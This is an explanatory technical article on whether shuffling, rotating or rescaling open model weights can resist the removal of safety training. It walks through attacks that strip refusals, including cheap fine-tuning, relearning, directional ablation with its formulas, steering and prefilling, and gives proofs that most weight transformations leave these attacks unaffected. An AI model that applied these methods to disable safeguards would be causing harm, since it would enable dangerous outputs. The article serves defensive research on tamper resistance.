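# Randomizing or obfuscating open model weights to resist safety removal

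## What is safety removal, and what would hiding or randomizing the weights change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Before release, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to keep harmful knowledge out of it. Safety removal means changing the released model so that these safeguards no longer work while its abilities remain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of models altered this way already circulate.

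One proposed defense is to make the weights themselves harder to modify. A developer might shuffle or rescale them, disguise them, lock some of them inside secure hardware, or give every recipient a different version. Many of these techniques come from efforts to stop rivals from stealing valuable models. Safety removal is a different problem, because the attacker already has the model with the developer's permission and only wants to change its behavior.

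### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by tables of weights, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list on. A toy network with two layers looks like this:

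output = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a function such as "replace every negative number with zero". Large models contain many such tables and functions. The numbers that pass between layers while the model runs are called activations. They depend on the request, while the weights stay the same.

Training sets the weights. The developer runs the model on a text, measures with a loss L how badly it predicted that text, and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight w the rate at which L changes as w moves. Every weight then takes a small step that lowers the loss:

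w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, starting from a finished model and using a smaller set of examples. It works equally well for adapting a model to legal drafting and for training it to stop refusing requests.

### What an open release hands over

Claude and ChatGPT run on computers that their developers control. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can screen both, limit the number of requests, close accounts or withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no access to those copies.

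The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights. Most models that the press calls "open source" belong in the last category, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. An attacker needs only the weights to run the model, read every activation, compute gradients and overwrite any number in the file, and can easily switch off any filters the developer ships with the model. Attacks on weights and internal states are therefore specific to open-weight models, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, while attacks through the prompt also threaten hosted models.

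The attacker also has the advantage of working offline, with unlimited, unmonitored attempts and time to wait for better tools. The developer cannot change copies that have already been downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other servers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, once a model is released, its developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Any protection built into the weights therefore has to withstand methods invented after release.

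### The routes to safety removal

Fine-tuning is the most flexible route. The attacker trains the model on examples in which it complies, and it refuses less often. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, on one graphics card and for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI.

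Relearning is fine-tuning that targets a different kind of safeguard, called unlearning, in which some developers try to make a trained model forget dangerous material. The knowledge often remains in the model. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods, making information the model still held accessible again.

Directional ablation, which its users also call abliteration, needs no training. In many chat models, activations on harmful requests differ from those on harmless ones along a fairly consistent direction r, and refusal depends on it. If r has length one and h is an activation, then

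h′ = h − (h · r) r

is the same activation with its component along r taken out. Directional ablation builds this subtraction into the weights, so that the edited model can no longer represent the direction. The edit takes a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor, according to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

Steering makes a similar change to the activations while the model runs, by adding or subtracting a multiple of some direction, and leaves the stored file unchanged.

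The last route changes neither weights nor activations directly. An attacker can word a request so that the model fails to refuse it, which also works on hosted models. An open-weight model offers something more convenient. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the request x and on the answer so far. Refusal training mostly acts on the opening words. A user who runs the model at home can write those opening words personally, a trick that goes by the name of prefilling. If the user fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, the model continues by drawing the next one from

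P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

and after an agreeable opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 ways of doing this on 50 models from six providers, using 179 plainly harmful requests. They counted a request as answered if any of the 23 worked and two separate judge models both rated the answer harmful enough. On that count success came close to 100% for nearly every model and reached 75% for the most resistant one. Larger models fared no better than smaller ones.

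Casper and colleagues also list pruning (deleting weights), merging a model with another, quantization (storing weights at lower precision) and distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). All of these can damage safeguards, though researchers have studied them less in combination with defenses.

### How well trained-in safeguards hold

Tamper-resistant training has not worked well so far. Its developers often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues find that the best of these defenses last several hundred steps when other teams attack them. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that tampering had succeeded on all 21 open-weight models in a joint study, which used the *TamperBench* (2026) test suite.

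Young found that newer models did not consistently resist refusal removal better than older ones. The study compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of models, using the same tools and the same nominal search budget. After directional ablation, the newer releases retained between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older ones. With a different method that optimises the edit directly, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. The results depended on the pair, the method and the budget, and Young ran the optimising method only once per model.

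Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model that an attacker can recover. Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering is ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defenses that developers add afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities.

A test from May 2026 shows how much that difference matters. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked two safeguards designed to counter harmful fine-tuning, using methods that involved no fine-tuning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe after them. SEAM ties harmful and useful learning together so that training the model on harmful material ruins its general performance.

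*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. It tested TAR against up to 26 such attackers and left jailbreaking through the prompt out of scope. The tests also did not cover directional ablation, which edits the weights without fine-tuning.

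Kuo and colleagues used directional ablation and a single fixed prefill on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the answers with an automatic judge on three standard collections of harmful prompts. Ablation raised the attack success rate from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, the rate reached 73% on one collection and more than 90% on the other two. TAR resisted better, with a rate of 26% on the collection where SEAM's was 73%.

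In these figures, a prompt counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked on it. This makes the attack look stronger, although ten well-chosen versions recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. On HarmBench, one of the prompt collections, the TAR model complied with 29% of requests before any attack, and the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same full search. TAR was relatively strong, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%.

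Prefilling on its own reached only 3% to 27% in this test. This doesn't prove that the safeguards resist prefilling, because Kuo and colleagues tried one stock phrase, while Struppek and colleagues tried 23 strategies with five variants each.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models against ablation as well. When they combined this training with TAR, ablation still succeeded on 67% of prompts and fine-tuning on 43%, which is better than no defense but far from safe. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate evaluation presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found a similar weakness in three other models, one of which had a self-destructing safeguard like SEAM. Defenses against fine-tuning stayed brittle when the attacker manipulated prompts or internal representations instead.

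### What an attack costs, and to whom

Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and further training, so a defense can at best make this difficult. The difficulty depends on how much skill, data, computing power and time an attack requires. Researchers often measure it in training steps because they are easy to count, but the number can mislead. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Making such an attack ten times as expensive would do very little to stop anyone who cares about the result.

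It has achieved more against someone who doesn't. A careless user may fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose and damage the safeguards by accident. Because this user isn't trying to remove them, a modest obstacle might prevent the damage, provided it doesn't also prevent the fine-tuning the user intended.

Hobbyists want to remove the safeguards but depend on tools that other people wrote. This group covers the ordinary users and skilled developers in Tse and colleagues' four-tier scheme, whose methods range from running published bypass tools to fine-tuning on a single machine. Skill was the main barrier at this level until the process was automated. In a Financial Times test published in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026), reporters removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The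 tool's creator told the reporters that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Disguising the weights in a way that defeats today's tool would stop many hobbyists, at least until someone updates it.

The well-funded attacker has engineers, private data and large computers, and corresponds to the upper two tiers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. OpenAI tested what such an attacker could do before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with access to web browsing and a coding environment. The result still fell short of o3, OpenAI's own closed model at the time. This finding is about one model's abilities in 2025 and is not evidence that the safeguards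 slowed anyone down.

Removing the safeguards from a very large model is expensive, but Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it no longer protects the model once someone with the means to run it decides to remove them. Tamirisa and colleagues also see a limit to how much protection is possible, since an attacker willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could simply train a model without safeguards. A hobbyist can avoid the cost of removal by downloading a model that a professional team has already unlocked.

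A well-funded attacker will also be adaptive, meaning they know the defense and design the attack against it. Hobbyists can run the same attack once such an attacker publishes a tool for it.

### Three aims

Proposals for altering the weights before release pursue three aims, and a scheme can achieve one while failing completely at the others.

Hiding the weights means a person can run the model but cannot read the numbers that make it work. Encryption and secure hardware are two ways to do this. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising but note that nobody has yet shown them working at the scale of frontier models.

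Slowing modification means leaving the weights visible but making them hard to change to the attacker's advantage. TAR and SEAM are attempts at this.

Making copies differ means giving each recipient different weights, in the hope that an attack prepared on one copy fails on another. This is easy to do. In the toy network above, swapping two rows of W₁ and the two matching columns of W₂ changes the file but leaves every output the same. Such a change is called a function-preserving transformation, and by itself it doesn't make a copy secret or hard to train.

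The table sets these aims against the attack routes.

| Attack route | Hiding the weights | Slowing modification | Making copies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Blocks it if the user can no longer compute gradients | The main target | A ready-made weight change may not fit; the attacker can still train the copy in hand |
| Relearning | As for fine-tuning | A target, but difficult while the knowledge remains in the model | As for fine-tuning |
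| Directional ablation | Blocks it if both weights and activations are unreadable | Helps only if the defense covers this kind of edit | A direction from one copy may fail on another; the attacker can find it again |
| Steering | Blocks it only if activations are out of reach | No direct effect, since the weights stay as they were | As for directional ablation |
| Prompting and prefilling | No effect while the user controls the text | No direct effect | No effect if all copies give the same outputs |

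The conditions in the first column are strict because making weights unreadable is not enough to block an attack. If a scrambled file still runs as ordinary software on the attacker's machine, the attacker can usually still compute gradients, because fine-tuning requires only that they can track how the output responds to changes in the weights, whatever order the weights are in.

The bottom row limits all three aims, because a function-preserving transformation leaves every output the same, including the output that follows a prefilled opening. Prefilling therefore succeeds exactly as often after the transformation as before it. Shuffling or disguising the weights can protect, at most, against attackers who need to look inside the model or change it, and the prefilling results suggest that many attackers need to do neither.

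## Does shuffling or rotating the weights make attacks harder?

Shuffling the weights mostly doesn't hinder fine-tuning or directional ablation, even though these attacks, unlike prefilling, act on the weights and activations. The proof starts with a list of the changes a developer can make to a model without altering what it computes.

### Rewriting a transformer without changing it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

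The feed-forward network is the two-layer network of the previous section with constants added:

output = W₂ · f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden unit, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, so that its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order and PᵀP = I. The developer replaces

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

Since f acts on every number separately, applying it before or after the reordering makes no difference, and

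W₂Pᵀ · f(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP · f(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ · f(W₁x + b₁)

In a small example with two hidden units, f replaces negative numbers with zero, the rows of W₁ are (1, 2) and (3, −1), b₁ is (0, −1), W₂ is (2, 5) and b₂ is zero. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units take the values 3 and 1, and the output is 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Swapping the two units moves every number in W₁, b₁ and W₂. The rows of W₁ become (3, −1) and (1, 2), b₁ becomes (−1, 0) and W₂ becomes (5, 2). The hidden values are now 1 and 3, and the output is still 5·1 + 2·3 = 11.

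Many recent models use a gated version, in which two matrices feed the hidden units and their results are multiplied together. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for this version, with P reordering the rows of both matrices and Pᵀ reordering the columns of the third. The paper is about whether one model descends from another, and it covers these transformations because someone hiding a copied model might use them.

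Rotating the hidden units would not work here, because it changes which numbers are negative and therefore which ones f sets to zero. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the surrounding weights cannot fully absorb such a change.

The residual stream does allow rotations. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so that RᵀR = I. The obstacle is the normalization step before each part of a layer. In the common version, RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ. Rotation leaves the size alone, but the scales treat each coordinate differently. The developer therefore folds them into the next matrix first, replacing W with W·diag(γ) and setting every scale to 1. After that,

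norm(Rx) = R · norm(x)

and the rest is bookkeeping. Every matrix that takes its input from the stream gets Rᵀ on its right, and every matrix that adds its output to the stream gets R on its left, a rule that *ARO* (2026) also sets out. If g stands for whatever happens inside a layer, the new layer computes

Rx + RW_out · g(W_inRᵀ · norm(Rx)) = R(x + W_out · g(W_in · norm(x)))

which is the old result, rotated. The table that turns tokens into vectors gets the same treatment, and the last matrix cancels R before the model produces its probabilities. Models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, need an exact conversion to RMSNorm first, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

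Engineers rotate model weights for reasons unrelated to security. *SliceGPT* (2024) introduced the method so that rows and columns could then be deleted, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to store weights in 4 bits. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) uses the same family of changes to mark individual copies, which helps establish ownership but doesn't protect safeguards.

Attention heads have symmetries of their own. A head scores how relevant one token y is to another token x by

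score = (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky) = xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky

up to a constant. Only the product W_QᵀW_K matters, so for any invertible matrix M the developer can replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The two changes cancel. The head's other pair of matrices, which determine what information it passes on, allows W_V → NW_V and W_O → W_ON⁻¹ for any invertible N. And because the model adds up the results of its heads, their order is free as well. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give nearly the whole catalogue with formulas, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) covers the attention part.

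Many current models have less of this freedom than the formulas suggest because they use rotary position encoding, which adds a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on the distance between tokens. M must be compatible with all of those rotations, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that this leaves a much smaller set of matrices. *GaugeQuant* reports that if M is a rotation, it has only one free angle for each pair of coordinates, so a 128-dimensional head has 64 free angles instead of 8,128. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the value and output matrices, although heads that share keys and values must also share the same change.

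Zhu and colleagues prove that applying six such transformations together preserves the outputs of a Llama-type model. Their proof omits rotary encoding from attention, so in an actual Llama the query and key rotations would have to be the restricted kind. In their experiment, they found no measurable difference between the output probabilities of Llama-2 7B and those of its rotated copy.

### A key nobody needs

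A permutation looks like an excellent secret. The feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1-8B are 14,336 units wide, and a list of n items has n! orderings. Stirling's formula gives the length in bits of a key that picks one of them:

log₂(n!) ≈ n·log₂n − n·log₂e + ½·log₂(2πn)

For n = 14,336, the three terms are roughly 197,942, 20,682 and 8, so the key has about 177,000 bits. Ordinary encryption uses 128 or 256. The model has 32 such layers, and the developer can shuffle each one independently, so the combined key has about 5.7 million bits, and no computer could try every possible key.

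A shuffled model runs as it is, so an attacker can fine-tune it without recovering the original order. All 14,336! orderings of a layer work equally well, including the one the developer released. The number of orderings therefore doesn't protect the model the way a long key protects an encrypted file, which is useless until someone finds the key.

An attacker needs the permutation for some purposes, such as reusing weight changes made on another copy. Even then, the number of possible permutations is a poor measure of the difficulty, because an attacker who has a related model can pair up units by similarity, which is a standard matching problem. A later section covers how well this works.

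### Why fine-tuning goes just as fast

Write all the weights of the model as one long vector θ. Each transformation above multiplies θ by some fixed matrix A and leaves the loss as it was:

L(Aθ) = L(θ)

This holds for every θ, so both sides have the same derivative. By the chain rule,

Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the gradient. For a permutation or a rotation, A is itself orthogonal, so AAᵀ = I, and multiplying both sides by A gives

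∇L(Aθ) = A∇L(θ)

The gradient of the transformed model is the transformed gradient. One step of gradient descent on the new copy is then

Aθ − η∇L(Aθ) = A(θ − η∇L(θ))

which is the transformed version of one step on the original. The same argument applies to the second step, and to every later one. If the attacker uses the same examples in the same order, the two models have equal losses and equal outputs after each step, and safeguards that would have disappeared after 200 steps disappear after 200 steps.

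For example, suppose the toy network's desired output is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for W₂ is (3, 1) in the original and (1, 3) in the swapped copy. After one step on all the weights and constants with a learning rate of 0.01, both networks output 10.02.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give essentially this proof for rotations. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that the proof still holds when gradient descent includes momentum, which averages recent gradients, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove a general version for safety removal. Training a transformed copy is equivalent to training the original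 with each gradient multiplied by A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ. That product is the identity for permutations and rotations but not for rescaling, which is therefore covered in its own section.

The proof doesn't cover a general invertible M inside an attention head, since such a matrix can stretch as well as rotate. It also doesn't cover folding the normalization scales, which is another form of rescaling and may itself change the speed of training. The proof therefore matches a rotated model to the folded original, and the match is exact only if the attacker keeps the folded scales fixed at 1 during training. An attacker can easily do that by leaving those scales out of training. Rounding also introduces tiny differences, as it does between any two runs on different hardware.

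### Adam and low-rank adapters

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that gives each weight its own step size. In simplified form,

w ← w − η · m / √v

where m is a running average of that weight's gradient and v a running average of the gradient squared. A permutation changes nothing here, because the averages move along with the weights they belong to. Zhu and colleagues name the exceptions, such as a training method that sets a different learning rate for each hidden unit according to its position in the list. Few attackers would choose one.

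Rotation is different, because Adam squares each gradient entry separately, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring. Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves the first weight by η and leaves the second unchanged. Now rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (3, 4). The original step, rotated the same way, would have length η and point along (0.6, 0.8). Adam instead moves both weights by η, which makes the step 41% longer and turns it about 8 degrees away from that direction.

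Maes and colleagues offer the best numbers on how much this matters in practice. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch, with Adam taking its steps in randomly rotated coordinates. When the rotation mixed all the model's parameters, training slowed by 16%, and a small image transformer slowed by 96%. A developer could not release a model rotated this way, because mixing weights from different layers changes what the model computes. The residual-stream rotation is milder. It mixes the weights leading into the same unit in matrices that take input from the stream, and the weights leaving the same unit in matrices that add to the stream. When Maes and colleagues tested these two kinds of mixing separately, the first caused no significant slowdown, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. The second slowed training, but less than the full rotation did.

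So 16% looks like an overestimate for a language model, though it comes from training a small model from scratch, and none of these experiments involved removing safeguards. A 16% increase would add less than $32 to the fine-tuning attack that Hadley priced at under $200.

Rotation may also send Adam to a different solution without making the solution worse. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but one of each pair had its query and key matrices rotated. The two stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, apart from rounding error, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) likewise finds that small rotations of the data can change the kind of boundary Adam learns between two classes. An attacker can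 avoid these effects by switching to plain gradient descent or to Muon, a newer optimizer that Singh shows is unaffected by such rotations. Maes and colleagues even found coordinates, computed from the gradients, in which Adam trained GPT-2 faster than in the ordinary ones.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the cheap form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. It leaves a matrix W frozen and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Suppose the developer has replaced W with RWSᵀ, where R and S are permutations or rotations. The adapter that does the same job on the new copy is RB together with ASᵀ, because

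RWSᵀ + (RB)(ASᵀ) = R(W + BA)Sᵀ

Training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with random noise. Applying R leaves B at zero. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so ASᵀ is as likely a starting point as A. For an attacker using gradient descent, training an adapter on the transformed copy is therefore equivalent to training one on the original with a different random seed. Individual runs may differ, but the average number of steps and the chance of success are the same. For other noise distributions, such as uniform, this still holds for permutations but only roughly for rotations.

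The argument again covers only permutations when the optimizer is Adam. Singh tested a related case, rotations inside the adapter, between B and A. The paired runs diverged from the first update, but their final losses on unseen data differed by at most 0.046 nats (the usual unit of language model loss) on an arithmetic task and 0.0008 on text. The rotation changed which adapter Adam found but had little effect on how well it performed.

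### Why directional ablation finds its target again

Directional ablation involves no training, so the gradient argument doesn't apply to it. It needs a separate proof, which is even simpler.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the standard recipe and tested it on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations h in the residual stream over each group, and took the difference:

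r = mean(h on harmful) − mean(h on harmless)

They did this at many places in the model and kept the candidate that worked best in a trial on held-out prompts. With r̂ as the same vector scaled to length one, they then edited every matrix that adds to the stream:

W → W − r̂r̂ᵀW

In a rotated copy each activation is Rh. The average of rotated vectors is the rotated average, so the recipe produces Rr where it used to produce r. The trial picks the same candidate as before, because it judges candidates by the model's answers, and those haven't changed. The matrix to edit is now RW, and the edit gives

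RW − (Rr̂)(Rr̂)ᵀRW = RW − Rr̂r̂ᵀRᵀRW = R(W − r̂r̂ᵀW)

This is the rotated version of the ablated original, so it answers every prompt as that model would. The attacker doesn't need to learn R or know that the developer rotated the weights. With no system prompt, the edit took Llama-2 7B to a 79.9% attack success rate on HarmBench, and any rotated copy would give the same figure apart from rounding.

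*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found geometrically distinct directions for them, but this doesn't help the defender. If an attacker removes several directions at once, each direction rotates in the same way, and so does the combined edit. The same is true of steering, because adding a multiple α of the rotated direction Rr to the rotated activation Rh gives Rh + αRr = R(h + αr).

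The symmetries in this catalogue don't give a developer a transformation more disruptive than a rotation. As Li and Shen explain, RMSNorm works only with rotations and reflections of the stream, plus one overall scale factor, and that factor drops out when the attacker scales r to length one.

Shuffling or rotating the weights doesn't affect attacks through the prompt, because every altered copy computes the same function as the original. A jailbreak suffix found on one copy therefore works on all of them. Automated searches for jailbreak text also work as before. Some of these searches use gradients to decide which tokens to change, but those gradients measure how the output responds to the input, which is the same in every copy.

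### What a shuffle does break

The proofs all assume that the attacker computes the attack on the same copy of the model they are attacking. The attack can fail if they use numbers from another copy.

The two toy networks both output 11 for the input (1, 1), but their average outputs 14. In the average, both rows of W₁ are (2, 0.5), b₁ is (−0.5, −0.5) and W₂ is (3.5, 3.5). The two hidden units have become identical, so the network has in effect lost one of them. Real models fail in the same way, and Li and Shen report that naively averaging independently trained networks can greatly increase loss. After they aligned the models using the symmetries above, the increase nearly vanished for language models with 160 million parameters and was small for models with billions. Singh found that aligned copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 weights merged without degrading performance.

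A ready-made adapter fails for the same reason, because adding BA to RWSᵀ does not give R(W + BA)Sᵀ. A task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from, fails too. Whether a published refusal direction r fails depends on what the developer changed. Shuffling hidden units does not change the residual stream's coordinates, so r still works. After a random rotation of the stream, the correct direction becomes Rr, which is almost perpendicular to r. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, such as Llama 3.1-8B, the typical overlap between the two is about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, so removing r would leave refusal almost untouched.

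Shuffling or rotating the weights therefore hinders people who apply other people's patches, but only slightly. They can rerun the published tool on their own copy, where it works as well as on the original weights, or download a complete unlocked model instead of a patch.

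## Can rescaling the weights make fine-tuning fail?

Rescaling the weights can make ordinary fine-tuning collapse within ten steps, which shuffling or rotating them cannot do. This stops people who fine-tune the released weights as they are, but an attacker who inspects the weights can usually undo the rescaling.

### Why scale matters when order doesn't

The simplest rescaling multiplies one matrix by a positive number α and divides its neighbor by α. In the toy network, the developer can multiply W₁ and b₁ by α and divide W₂ by α without changing the output, because replacing negative numbers with zero gives f(αz) = αf(z). The developer can do the same in an attention head by replacing W_Q with αW_Q and W_K with W_K/α. This still works with rotary position encoding, because scaling and rotating a vector give the same result in either order.

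Shuffled and rotated copies train as fast as the original because their transformation A only reorders or rotates the gradient. A matrix A that stretches also changes the size of the steps. One step of gradient descent on the new copy, translated back into the original weights, is

θ ← θ − η · A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ · ∇L(θ)

The matrix A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ, the inverse of AᵀA, is a preconditioner, meaning that it multiplies the gradient before each step. If A multiplies a weight by 10, the preconditioner makes that weight's steps 100 times smaller, and if A divides the weight by 10, it makes them 100 times larger.

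Take a model with just two weights, u and v, whose output is their product and whose target is 2. The loss is

L = ½(uv − 2)²

and its gradient is (uv − 2)·v for u and (uv − 2)·u for v. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the balanced copy to u = v = 1.1, and the product rises from 1 to 1.21. The lopsided copy goes to u = 10.01 and v = 1.1, with a product of 11.01. Two more steps take it to about −71 and then −2,865, and training has blown up.

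The limit comes from the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature. At a solution of this problem, the largest curvature is u² + v². When u = v = √2, it equals 4, so the learning rate must stay below 0.5. When u = 10 and v = 0.2, it is about 100, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.02.

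An attacker could choose a lower learning rate. At 0.01 the lopsided copy reaches 2.0002 in a single step, so the rescaling has made this problem easier. Rescaling can slow training when one learning rate has to suit weights on very different scales. Suppose the model must also learn a second product whose two weights both start at 1. At a rate of 0.1 that product passes 1.9 in seven steps, but at 0.01, the rate that suits the lopsided pair, it takes more than 70. A high condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, can make training slow even at the best available rate.

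An attacker can remove the problem by undoing the rescaling, even without knowing α. They can see from the file that u and v multiply to 1, so they can set both to 1. In a real attention head, they could make W_Q and W_K about equal in size.

Adam reduces the effect without removing it. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step takes the lopsided copy to u = 10.1 and v = 0.2, with a product of 2.02. The product changes about five times as much as the balanced copy's, compared with almost 50 times as much under plain gradient descent.

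### A test on filtered models

Rescaling also raises doubts about measuring tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology.

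In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues attacked the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart by fine-tuning all their weights on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They trained on 1,173 questions and held back 100. Each run used plain gradient descent on small batches, with a fixed learning rate and 293 updates, and they did three runs per condition with the questions in different orders. In two of the four conditions they first rescaled the queries and keys of every attention head, which takes one pass through the file and no training.

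| Model | Query scale α | Final training accuracy | Final held-out accuracy | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model by a factor of 8 eliminated its disadvantage in training accuracy and closed more than half of the gap on held-out questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 made it slower to attack than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text and the rescaling itself did not change its answers. Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once researchers account for the scale of the weights.

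Four conditions are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. By the paper's own reasoning, an attacker will pick the fastest-learning version of each model, so the two models should be compared at the scales at which each learns fastest. The experiment rescaled the unfiltered model only to slow it down. Rescaling it by a factor of 8 might have sped it up too and restored part of the gap. The filtered model also stayed 6 points behind on held-out questions, which test what it learned beyond the answers it saw. The attack used 293 updates on quiz questions, far fewer than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The October paper restricts the finding on these models to its own runs and budget.

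Good evidence supports the narrower lesson that the number of steps an attack needs depends partly on how the developer happened to scale the weights. The step count therefore doesn't measure how much a model knows. A claim of resistance has to hold for whichever equivalent version of the weights takes the fewest steps to attack, among those the attacker can easily produce.

The same paper proves that even removing information completely does not guarantee slow recovery. Its example is a model that outputs a·x, where the input x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer, but the input still does. The gradient at that point is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and the model is always right.

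Two smaller experiments show how much the effect depends on the learning rate. After training BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to confuse two categories of news, Rosati and colleagues rescaled its queries and keys by 32. Recovery then took 25 steps instead of 280, in a single pair of runs. The comparison used the best of three learning rates for each version, which was the highest in both cases, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the difference. In the other experiment, they shrank a frozen matrix to 2% of its size, and recovery went from 1 step to about 306. Multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 would reproduce the 1-step run exactly.

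### Spectral deformation

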